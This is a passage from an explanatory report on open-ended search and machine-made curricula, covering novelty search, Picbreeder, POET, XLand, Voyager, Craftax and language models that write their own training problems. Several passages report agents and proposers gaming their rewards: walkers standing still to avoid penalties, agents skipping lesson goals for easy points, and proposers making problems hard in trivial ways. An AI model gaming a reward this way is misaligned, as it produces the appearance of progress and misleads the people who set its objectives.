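Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply "better". They suggest using it to find a rough solution, then refining that solution with an ordinary score. They also report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Searching for novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while combining novelty with closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions.

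Novelty search also produced smaller networks. In the easier maze, its solutions averaged about 25 connections, compared with 67 for the ordinary method. For the walking robot, the figures were about 88 and 273.

### Picbreeder

The other famous experiment had no target. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and clicked on the ones they liked, and the program made new pictures by randomly changing the chosen ones. Visitors could publish the results and continue from each other's pictures. After seven years, the site had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users, according to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

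A small neural network draws each picture. It takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the point's shade or colour. Most such networks draw meaningless blobs, but visitors found butterflies, cars and apples. The best-known picture is a skull. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and someone who wanted a skull would have had no reason to keep the doughnut.

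Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to recreate six Picbreeder pictures by using each as a target for evolution. They used the same software but replaced the visitors' choices with a score for similarity to the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it again | Connections in the original | Connections when evolved again |
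|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 5 | 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | 57 | – |

With 150 pictures in each generation, a failed run tried about 4.5 million pictures. The visitors had reached the skull after 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 in total. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would make the search worse, because it would score the doughnut even lower.

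This comparison is less even than it looks, because the visitors never had to produce a skull and could have published a teapot instead. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as a target only after someone had found it, and they concede that anyone trying to breed it again from scratch would almost certainly fail. They reply that a search should get credit for regularly finding something interesting, not for finding the same thing twice. That standard is reasonable for art, but it doesn't suit a search for a treatment for a particular disease.

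Picbreeder is also weak evidence for machines that set their own goals, because the software only made random changes and over a thousand people chose which results to keep. Picbreeder is at grade 1 when judged by what it left to the machine. It is evidence against guiding a search by resemblance to a fixed target, and if anything it suggests that people are good at choosing steps without one.

### Models in place of the visitors

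Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors who did the choosing with vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. The models learned how the site worked but got no instructions about what to look for, so this is close to grade 4. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations, and Earle and colleagues repeated each setting six times. They measured how well the pictures covered a list of 1,824 everyday things, how varied the pictures looked, and how varied their subjects were. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

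| Who chose | Everyday things | Visual variety | Variety of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| A model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| A model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The model's choices produced more recognisable pictures than random choices did, but hardly more varied ones. It often published dozens of small variations on one form. Earle and colleagues then began each session with one of 1,000 invented personalities, such as someone looking for the dry red of terracotta. This brought variety close to the human level, but 10–20% of the pictures were noisy patterns that depicted nothing. These may have inflated the score for subjects.

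The model in the table is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025. The result may be out of date, although the model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on the same test. At least for these models, removing the target was not enough to produce variety. Picbreeder seems to have worked in large part because many different people used it.

### Keeping the target and the variety

Other methods have since done better with Picbreeder's pictures as targets. In Earle and colleagues' summary of the results, evolution towards a single objective fails, adding a quality-diversity method helps, and gradient descent works well. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts all the connections a little at a time to reduce the error. All three have the same target, so the target alone can't explain Woolley and Stanley's failures.

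The best-known quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites, the algorithm that escapes the trap in the airport example. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced it in 2015. In a maze, it differs from novelty search by dividing the maze into a grid and storing the fastest robot that has stopped in each square. The program picks a stored robot at random, changes its network slightly, and stores the new version if it stops in an empty square or is faster than the robot already there.

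A robot that stops far from the goal can therefore survive and later have a descendant that reaches it. Novelty search would not favor a faster robot over a slower one that stopped in the same place, but MAP-Elites keeps improving its robots after filling the grid. Goal switching happens when a descendant takes over a square far from its parent's. POET, a later system that generates training environments, moves solutions between environments in a similar way.

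People choose the grid, though it can be quite coarse. Lehman and Stanley tried novelty search with the final position rounded to a grid, using 24 grids of different sizes. All but 4 of 960 runs solved the hard maze within 500,000 candidates. The search was slowest with a grid of only 16 squares, taking about three times as long as with exact positions.

### The same picture from a different network

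Gradient descent can train a network to reproduce the skull almost perfectly, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does not settle the matter in favour of targets, because the network produces the image in a worse way.

The researchers converted the Picbreeder network into a standard layered form. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random connection strengths, to match the skull image point by point. Networks of this kind are unusually easy to inspect because their inputs are points in a picture, so one can draw each neuron's response as a picture too.

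In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork in which the two sides don't match until the final layer. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas similar changes to the trained network just distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) had already studied how readily Picbreeder networks change in useful ways.

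Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) puts the idea in causal terms by noting that two networks can agree on everything an observer sees and still respond differently when someone intervenes.

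Kumar and colleagues worry that large models have the same flaw, and that it would do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where there are few examples to learn from. They note that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They say the flaw may still be there, hidden by better training coverage. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test from a model's answers.

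The experiment's direct evidence is much narrower, covering only three pictures and small networks that each draw one of them. The two methods also differ in ways besides whether they have a target. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and the people choosing among them probably liked symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of a target matters most, because Woolley and Stanley used the same growing algorithm with targets and got bloated networks. But that evidence comes only from the three simplest pictures, since the other runs never reached their targets. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's method is superior, and they allow that a different kind of gradient descent might avoid the problem.

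### Order without an open-ended search

Several papers followed up the idea in 2026. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether orderly networks are better at keeping old skills when they learn new ones, which neural networks often fail to do. They trained networks on only part of a picture, first to produce a changed version, such as a skull with an open mouth, and then to restore the original. After each of 30 rounds, they checked the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder networks kept it largely intact, while the ordinary ones gradually spoiled it.

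The advantage disappeared when the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, a mark that doesn't fit the way the network draws a face. Most of the other changes came from adjusting the Picbreeder networks themselves, which may have favoured those networks. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model make new versions of the skull, including one with a smaller nose and one with a different open mouth. The advantage held for these, though not every edit worked equally well. They also trained new networks to imitate the internal organisation of the Picbreeder ones, and these forgot less than ordinary networks. So a network can gain some of the benefit without an open-ended search, at least if it has an orderly network to copy.

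In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, a separate group (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for order without a network to copy. They trained networks on fixed pictures and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 connections to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns inside it. They then changed each connection slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The share of connections that passed this test was highest at a particular number of layers, which differed between pictures. Standard ways of removing connections scored zero. Gradient descent never fully reached the order of the Picbreeder originals, but it came closer when the network had a suitable shape.

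Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, went further and directly rewarded a network for orderly internal activity. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct that activity, and trained the first to match its target while keeping its activity easy to compress. When the first network learned to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, its internal patterns followed the butterfly's structure much better than those of an ordinarily trained network.

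Whether a pattern looks orderly is partly a matter of taste, so Sheppard and colleagues also used division modulo 97, a task with a clear measure of success. A small network built like a language model usually memorises its training examples quickly and only much later learns to solve problems it hasn't seen. With the extra reward, it learned to solve unseen problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as with a standard method alone.

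Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2025 study, which suggested that orderly networks might require an open-ended search. The new paper concludes that gradient descent may also produce them "through clever regularization", meaning an extra term in the score. This evidence, too, comes only from small networks so far, but people set the target in every one of these experiments and could make order a second objective.

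## Experiments on machine-made and hand-made curricula in virtual worlds

Novelty search and Picbreeder looked for good designs. Training a learner also requires choosing its exercises, because what it can learn next depends on what it has already practised. In games and simulators, researchers can keep the learner the same and vary whether its exercises are chosen by a program, at random or by a person. Most of the experiments compare programs with random choice. Only a few include a curriculum made by people, and those curricula were rather weak baselines.

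### POET

POET is a program that invents training tasks without working towards a fixed final task. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it with a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. The walker scores more the farther it travels and loses 100 points if it falls. It passes a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

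POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

1. It trains each walker on its own course.
2. Every so often, it copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and changes the copies at random, for example by widening the gaps.
3. It discards a new course if the walker that comes with it scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and it favours courses unlike earlier ones.
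4. It tries the walkers on each other's courses, and a walker that does better than the current one takes its place.

Nobody gives POET a final course to aim for, so it is at grade 3 of goal autonomy. People chose the kinds of obstacle, the score and the rule that a worthwhile course should be new and neither too easy nor too hard.

The researchers then tried other ways of solving courses that POET had solved. In one test, they trained new walkers directly on five hard courses, with five attempts at each. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the pass mark of 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles because standing still loses fewer points than falling, so they got stuck as a hill climber does on a deceptive score.

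In the other test, the walker started on flat ground, and some of the obstacles grew slightly larger with each new course until they matched the target. The walker moved to the next course once it scored 200. The researchers tried this method on 18 targets, five times each. The method often worked on the easiest targets but not on the harder ones, which combined obstacles such as wide gaps and very rough ground.

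### Was the straight path a fair rival?

The straight path was at a disadvantage partly because all the targets came from courses that POET had already solved, so a course that defeated POET could not appear in the test. Woolley and Stanley's attempt to breed the skull again had the same problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

The training budgets were also less equal than they sound. Each straight-path run got as much training as POET had used on the chain of courses leading to that target. This left out POET's training on all the other branches, even though nobody could have known beforehand which branch would succeed.

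No expert designed the path either. The obstacles that grew at each step were chosen at random. An expert might have taught gaps and stumps separately before combining them, or sent a walker with bad posture back to an easier course.

POET did something like this by accident. One walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees. POET put a copy on a course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

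When the researchers switched off such transfers in three new runs, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. This suggests that much of its advantage came from keeping many half-trained walkers and moving them between courses. An engineer with a fixed target could do the same, as MAP-Elites does when it keeps low-scoring plans on the way to a good one. Neither POET paper tested transfers with a fixed target.

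Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, gave the hand-made curriculum a better chance, using a method that an engineer might try in practice. They took 15 target courses from five new POET runs, flattened each one, then raised the ground back to its full height in steps of 2%. Both of the training algorithms they tested solved some of the courses from early in POET's runs, but did far worse than POET on those from the middle and failed on the late ones.

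As Wang and colleagues argue, the result supports statement 2, because the obvious steps failed and POET found others that worked. It is less informative about statement 3, because the test compared a single path with many connected paths and changed who chose the steps at the same time.

### Who raised POET's ceiling

The original POET ran out of new challenges after about 20,000 rounds. Its courses could contain only a few types of obstacle, all with regular shapes. The 2020 version draws the ground with a small neural network that can grow more complex, so it can produce almost any landscape.

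This created a difficulty, because the old measure of whether a course was new relied on a list of features such as stump height. The researchers replaced it with a comparison of how courses rank the walkers, so a course counts as new if it puts them in an unusual order. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and may come last on flat ground but first among tall stumps. On the original courses, this measure needed 82% more computation than the hand-made one to produce the same variety, but it works for landscapes that nobody has described in advance.

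With these changes, POET was still finding and solving new challenges after 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after the first 30,000. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues expect even this version to stop eventually, because the walker can physically cross only a limited range of landscapes.

The program therefore got past its earlier limit when people gave it a richer world and better tools for searching that world. Greater freedom to choose goals can't explain the improvement, because the program was at grade 3 both before and after.

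### XLand and AdA

POET's walkers tend to specialise in particular courses, but DeepMind wanted one agent that could handle many tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand, a three-dimensional world in which a program combines landscapes, objects, other players and goals. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to stay out of an opponent's sight.

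At any given moment, most tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from. XLand's selection program therefore tests each proposed task in ten games with the agent and ten with a player that acts at random. With one possible setting, it accepts a task only if the agent beats the random player by more than 2 points in all ten games but never scores more than 450 out of 900. It also rejects tasks that the random player does well on.

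Removing only this filter reduced performance by about 65%. Performance was measured as the score that the agent equals or exceeds on 90% of the tasks, which depends more on broad competence than on excelling at a few games. The full system eventually scored at least some points on every test task that a person could solve.

The project had a target, despite the "open-ended" in its title. The researchers trained several agents at once, each with its own settings for the filter. From time to time they compared the agents on a separate set of tasks and copied the settings of those that did better across the whole range. People had specified the kinds of tasks in that set. The system is closer to grade 2, because the machine chose exercises that improved results on a test defined by people.

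A later DeepMind project extended XLand with hidden rules, such as two objects vanishing when they touch. An agent gets several attempts at each task and has to work out the rules as it goes. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained the agent AdA on a pool of 25 billion of these tasks and compared three ways of choosing among them:

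- drawing tasks at random
- filtering out tasks that are too easy or too hard, much as in the 2021 project
- keeping an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, or room for improvement

Both automatic methods clearly beat random choice, and the archive did best, especially when AdA had many attempts at a task. The team ran each version only once, saying that results had varied little between runs. On 30 tasks written by hand, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players did.

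Neither project compared its selection program with a hand-made curriculum. Ordering 25 billion tasks by hand would be impractical, but people could have chosen broad stages, such as navigation first and hidden rules later.

Automatic selection is also limited by the tasks in the pool. In one hand-written task, which people solved but AdA did not, a player has to use one object as a tool to move another. The Adaptive Agents Team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. A human teacher who saw this failure could add more tool problems. The team also found that a pool of 25 billion tasks produced a better agent than one of 200 million. Both findings fit the view of Hughes and colleagues that AdA levelled off partly because its tasks were not rich enough.

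### Measuring what is worth practising

Researchers call this line of work unsupervised environment design. A "teacher" program chooses training worlds that score highly on some measure, and a "student" agent learns to do well in them. Random choice is the special case in which every world gets the same score.

Regret is a popular measure, but calculating it exactly requires knowing the best possible way to play, which nobody knows in a complicated world. Teachers therefore use estimates. *No Regrets* (Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) found that two common estimates have little to do with whether the student can learn from a world, according to a summary by Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using learnability instead. If the student succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, learnability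 is

$$p(1-p).$$

A world that the student solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores zero.

Mitsides and colleagues compared several of these methods in Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters on increasingly dangerous floors. One method chose worlds by estimated regret, another by learnability, and a third reused batches of random worlds. None beat ordinary training, which gave the agent a new random world every time and produced an average score of 41.59.

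The teachers in this Craftax test had different choices from those in the AdA experiment, so the two results are less opposed than they look. In XLand, one task may require an agent to stand near a ball and another to outwit an opponent. In Craftax, the teachers could choose only the layout of the land. Every layout had the same rules and required the same skills in the same order, so there was little to gain from choosing well. The learnability method also used part of its budget to test worlds, which left less for training.

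Learnability is also flawed, because it can give the highest possible score to a world that teaches nothing. If a coin toss decides the outcome, the student will succeed half the time forever, and the world will keep that score. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring learning progress, the change in the success rate over time, which would be zero in the coin-toss world.

The opposite mistake is to abandon a task just before the student succeeds. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, give an example from the strategy game StarCraft. A team of agents lost every battle in one scenario, so the scenario's learnability was zero. But a recording showed the team gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then losing to the last enemy. A model that can interpret video recommended more practice on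 the same scenario, and the team went on to win about 80% of the time.

The model chose each battle from a fixed list, following an instruction to recommend an interesting next task. Pantè and colleagues report that this produced better curricula than numerical measures or the same model without the video. They compare the model with video to a sports coach who watches a match instead of reading about it. A human coach could presumably have spotted the near miss too, but none took part in the experiment.

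### Borrowing a human sense of interest

Learning progress doesn't measure whether a skill is worth having. A household robot could make steady progress for years by arranging cutlery in slightly different patterns. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) tries to avoid this by asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting. *OMNI* argues that simple formulas for how interesting a task is tend to fail once a program optimises them, because the program finds ways to score highly without doing anything worthwhile.

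One of their experiments uses Crafter, a simpler relative of Craftax. The researchers picked 15 tasks from the game as interesting, then added 90 dull variations, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. The program first weights each task by the agent's learning progress, then multiplies the weight by 0.001 if the language model, here GPT-3, classifies the task as boring.

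A rough calculation shows what the model adds. Random choice would pick one of the 15 interesting tasks only 1.3% of the time. Suppose the agent makes equal progress on the interesting and dull tasks and none on the very hard ones. Learning progress alone would then pick an interesting task in 15 of 105 cases, or 14%. If the model labels every task correctly, the share rises to

$$\frac{15}{15+90\times0.001}\approx 99.4\%.$$

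Zhang and colleagues report that their method beat both random choice and learning progress alone in Crafter and two other simulated worlds. The Crafter test favours the method, though, because the researchers decided which tasks were interesting and made the dull ones by changing a number. Anyone with their list could have written the same filter by hand. The language model would be more useful in a world with too many tasks for people to sort.

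Zhang and colleagues suggest that one could see the method as "AI selecting its own next task to learn". That is grade 3 in this report's terms. The model supplies the judgement, but it learned that judgement from human writing and is instructed to help the agent learn as many interestingly different skills as possible. The method therefore depends on a human standard, which counts against the idea that a machine must invent its own.

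*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the language model write new environments as computer programs instead of choosing tasks from a fixed list set by people. It still uses a human notion of what is interesting. According to Mitsides and colleagues, it focuses more on finding individual interesting behaviours than on building a sequence that leads to harder skills.

### Voyager and the ten-step list

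In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared a machine-made curriculum with a random one and a hand-made one. The agent, Voyager, plays the building game Minecraft by writing small programs. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes code to carry it out, checks whether the code worked and, if it did, stores it in a library for later use. The researchers set the overall goal, "discovering as many diverse things as possible", so Voyager is at grade 3.

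Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. With a random curriculum, the number fell by 93%, which would leave about four. That curriculum drew its tasks from 101 items in any order, so the agent might have to make a diamond sword before it had any wood. The comparison shows that order matters a great deal in a game where most tools require other tools, but almost any sensible order would have done better than a random one.

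The hand-made curriculum was a list of ten steps towards mining a diamond:

1. Mine three logs.
2. Make a crafting table.
3. Make a wooden pickaxe.
4. Mine 11 cobblestones.
5. Make a stone pickaxe.
6. Make a furnace.
7. Mine three pieces of iron ore.
8. Smelt the ore.
9. Make an iron pickaxe.
10. Mine a diamond.

Guanzhi Wang and colleagues report that this list did worse than Voyager's own curriculum, and they point out that it takes expertise to write and can't adapt to the agent's situation. But they measured success by how many different items the agent collected. An agent that followed the list perfectly would collect perhaps a dozen kinds, counting planks and sticks, and then have nothing left to do. Someone who wanted 63 different items would have written a different list. A fair test of this list would have been which agent reached a diamond first, and Voyager itself made a diamond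 tool in only one of three runs.

Voyager's steps were also largely foreseeable. GPT-4 had learned from the internet, where players have described in detail what to make in Minecraft and in what order. It proposed a few items that don't exist in the game, such as a copper sword. The experiment shows that a language model can adapt known advice to a particular situation, for example by suggesting that an agent collect cactus and sand if it starts in a desert. It doesn't test whether a machine can find steps that no person knows.

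A later test gives more support to broad exploration. The researchers put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four targets, which GPT-4 broke down into subgoals. The agent attempted each target three times, with and without the library it had built while exploring.

| Target | Rounds with the library | Rounds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (succeeded in 2 of 3 runs) |
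| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Skills that the agent had learned without these targets in mind helped it reach them faster, as we would expect if the stepping-stone argument is right. This is also a good reason for people with a target to let an agent explore freely first. But the experiment didn't test an agent that built its library from a broad syllabus written by people, so it can't show that the agent had to choose the tasks itself.

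### A fixed game with machine-made steps

The Craftax experiment by Mitsides and colleagues is more informative about self-set goals, because their own method, a clear case of grade 2, always keeps the human-chosen target of doing well in the standard game. An open-weight language model, Qwen3-235B, writes modified versions of the game for the agent to practise on, and a fifth of the training always takes place in the standard version.

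The model is given the agent's success rates on various tasks and starts from an earlier version that the agent solves at least half the time. One early version provided extra materials and ready-made workstations to help the agent learn to make iron armour. Once the agent was good at this, the model removed the help. Later versions added more monsters and sent the agent down to a deeper floor.

At first, the agent could skip the difficult part of these lessons and still earn easy rewards, because the game gives points for simple things such as eating. The researchers therefore added a bonus for completing a lesson's goal, worth at least twice the agent's average score in the standard game.

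With this curriculum, the agent's average score rose about 17%, from 41.59 to 48.55. It made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best of the other methods, and reached the second floor in 32%, compared with 9%. It also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of games, while agents trained by the other methods never defeated one.

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time:

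| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Random choice of which earlier version to build on | 46.44 |
| Medium-sized language model | 45.88 |
| Small language model | 44.38 |
| Model sets each lesson's goal but can't change the game | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training without a curriculum | 41.59 |
| Model sees neither earlier lessons nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Letting the model choose goals for the lessons brought little benefit by itself. Most of the gain came from changing the practice games so that the agent could reach those goals, and the gain disappeared when the model had no information about the agent's progress. Randomly choosing which earlier version to build on lowered the average score only slightly, but the agent then almost never defeated the gnomes. Good earlier versions seem to matter most for learning the skills furthest from the agent's current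 abilities.

This comparison is also unfair, because the older methods could change only the layout of the land, while the language model could rewrite the rules and hand out equipment. The researchers also gave the model a description of the game, several starting lessons and a programming interface. A person with the same interface might have written good lessons too, but the experiment didn't test this.

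Even so, the agent got past obstacles that stopped ordinary training, without giving up the target. This counts against Clune's doubts about distant targets, because the learner began far from the gnomes and the program bridged the distance with steps based on what the learner could already do. But Craftax is a small world compared with science, and its target gives plenty of points along the way, so a defender of Clune's view could reply that the score was never very sparse.

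### The missing comparison

These experiments give good evidence that a curriculum should adapt to the learner, at least when the available tasks differ in what they teach, but much weaker evidence about who should set the goals. People built every world and decided what the agents could do in it. They also set either the target or the standard for a worthwhile task, so none of the systems reached grade 4.

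None of the experiments changed only who set the goals. Researchers could do this in Craftax, for example, by training two copies of the same learner, one toward a target set by humans and the other toward goals it chooses itself. Both copies would have the same language model to write their exercises and the same freedom to keep old solutions. Researchers could then test both on tasks that neither had seen.

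A fair test of hand-made curricula would also need people who can watch the learner and change their plans. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues demonstrated something like this with Voyager. The agent couldn't see, so people took over the curriculum and broke large building projects into smaller steps. With human guidance, it built a house. The researchers didn't compare this with Voyager's own choice of steps. No person could plan billions of XLand tasks this way, but people could review the general direction every few days and leave the individual exercises to a program.

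## Experiments on language models that write their own training problems

A language model can write its own exercises, so it can train without a game or a simulator. Usually, one copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems and another copy, the solver, tries to solve them. A verifier, such as a program that runs code, checks the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts both copies based on the results. Researchers can change what the proposer sees or is rewarded for without changing the solver. This comes close to a comparison in which only the source of the goals changes, which the experiments in virtual worlds lacked.

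### How to reward a proposer

A proposer that earned a reward for every unsolved problem could write nonsense, and one that earned a reward for every solved problem could ask for 1 + 1 forever. Most systems therefore reward problems that the solver sometimes fails. Let $s$ be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, give the proposer

$$r=1-s \quad\text{if } 0<s<1,\qquad r=0 \text{ otherwise},$$

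so the best problems are those that the solver only just manages now and then. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

$$r=1-2\left|s-\tfrac12\right|,$$

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and subtract a penalty when the proposer writes many similar questions.

| Solver's success rate | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
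| Reward in R-Zero, before the penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both formulas closely resemble the learnability measure $p(1-p)$ for game worlds and have a similar weakness. They measure how hard a problem is for the solver, but equally hard problems can differ greatly in how much they teach. Systems that rely on such a reward alone are at grade 3 of goal autonomy, because people choose the subject, the verifier and the standard for a good problem, and the model chooses the problems without aiming at a final task.

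### Training without human problems

In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes problems and solves them. It writes short Python programs with inputs, and a computer runs them to get the outputs. Each program can be used for three kinds of exercise. If a program doubles a number, for example, the model might have to work out what the program returns for 7, find an input that makes it return 14, or write the program after seeing pairs such as 3 and 6. The computer checks every answer by running code. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input.

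Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and maths problems. Their best model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) averaged 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier model of that size, whose training had used 57,000 problems curated by people. But the two had started from different versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sorting the results by starting model gives a more mixed picture:

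| Starting model | Before training | Best with curated problems | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Self-written problems gave clearly better results than curated ones only when the model was already good at code. In maths, several seven-billion-parameter models trained on curated maths problems did better than either Absolute Zero model of that size. The best of them averaged 45.8%, compared with 39.1% for the better Absolute Zero model. Still, it is impressive that a model came anywhere near that level in maths by practising on small Python puzzles.

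The "zero" in the name refers to the number of training problems written by people. The starting model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and people chose Python and the three kinds of exercise. Zhao and colleagues had in mind a future in which AI surpasses people and can learn little from tasks they write. This is one of the more plausible arguments for statement 3, that an AI must choose its own goals, but it concerns only the supply of exercises, and an AI could write all of its own exercises while people still chose what it was training for.

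R-Zero's proposer writes maths questions in ordinary language, and its solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, without a computer to check it. Training uses a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one, which removes questions that are too easy and many that make no sense. After three rounds, the average maths score of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, rose from 42.6% to about 49.1%.

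Part of that gain came simply from having new questions. The solver reached 45.0% when Huang and colleagues trained it on questions from an untrained proposer. With the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, such questions accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement.

### Why the gains stop

R-Zero's progress doesn't last. A version with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round and then got worse, while a version with 4 billion improved for three rounds before declining. Huang and colleagues saw the decline at every size they tested, though it started later in larger models.

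Wrong answers are one cause. As the questions become harder, the most common answer is less often correct. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *SPICE* that the share of correct labels in R-Zero fell from 79% to 63%, so by the end the solver was being trained on wrong answers to more than a third of the questions.

The questions also become more alike, which researchers call diversity collapse. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions. Their measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. The questions also got harder for the solver, but mainly because they were longer.

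A reliable verifier ensures correct labels, but the proposer's reward still depends on difficulty, and it can make problems difficult in trivial ways. The solver can also cause training to break down. Some training methods make its attempts at a given problem nearly identical, so that it either always succeeds or always fails. The proposer then gets zero reward for every problem and has nothing to learn from.

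### The same solver with and without a target

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to get past this plateau in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Their experiment is the closest available test of self-set goals against goals that people set. The problems were theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They took 5,000 theorems based on maths problems from school to undergraduate level and removed those that another model judged impossible because of errors in translation, which left 3,323. The aim was to prove as many of these as possible, starting from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained on Lean.

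Three copies of this model have different jobs. In each round:

1. For every theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the conjecturer (the proposer) writes one that is related but should be easier.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target theorem and each new one, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide reads each new theorem alongside its target and scores it from 0 to 1. A high score means that the theorem is relevant, has a simple conclusion and contains no redundant assumptions.
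4. Training updates the solver on its correct proofs of the harder problems, and the conjecturer on the reward

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is zero if the solver never proves the new theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise it is $1-s$, as in Absolute Zero. The reward is the product of $R_{\text{solve}}$ and the guide's score, so it is high only when both are high. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts and the guide gives 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. An equally hard theorem with a guide score of 0.1 gets 0.075.

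The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning on the 3,323 theorems, with the best of three training methods and no new problems. To compare where the methods would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved at least once:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

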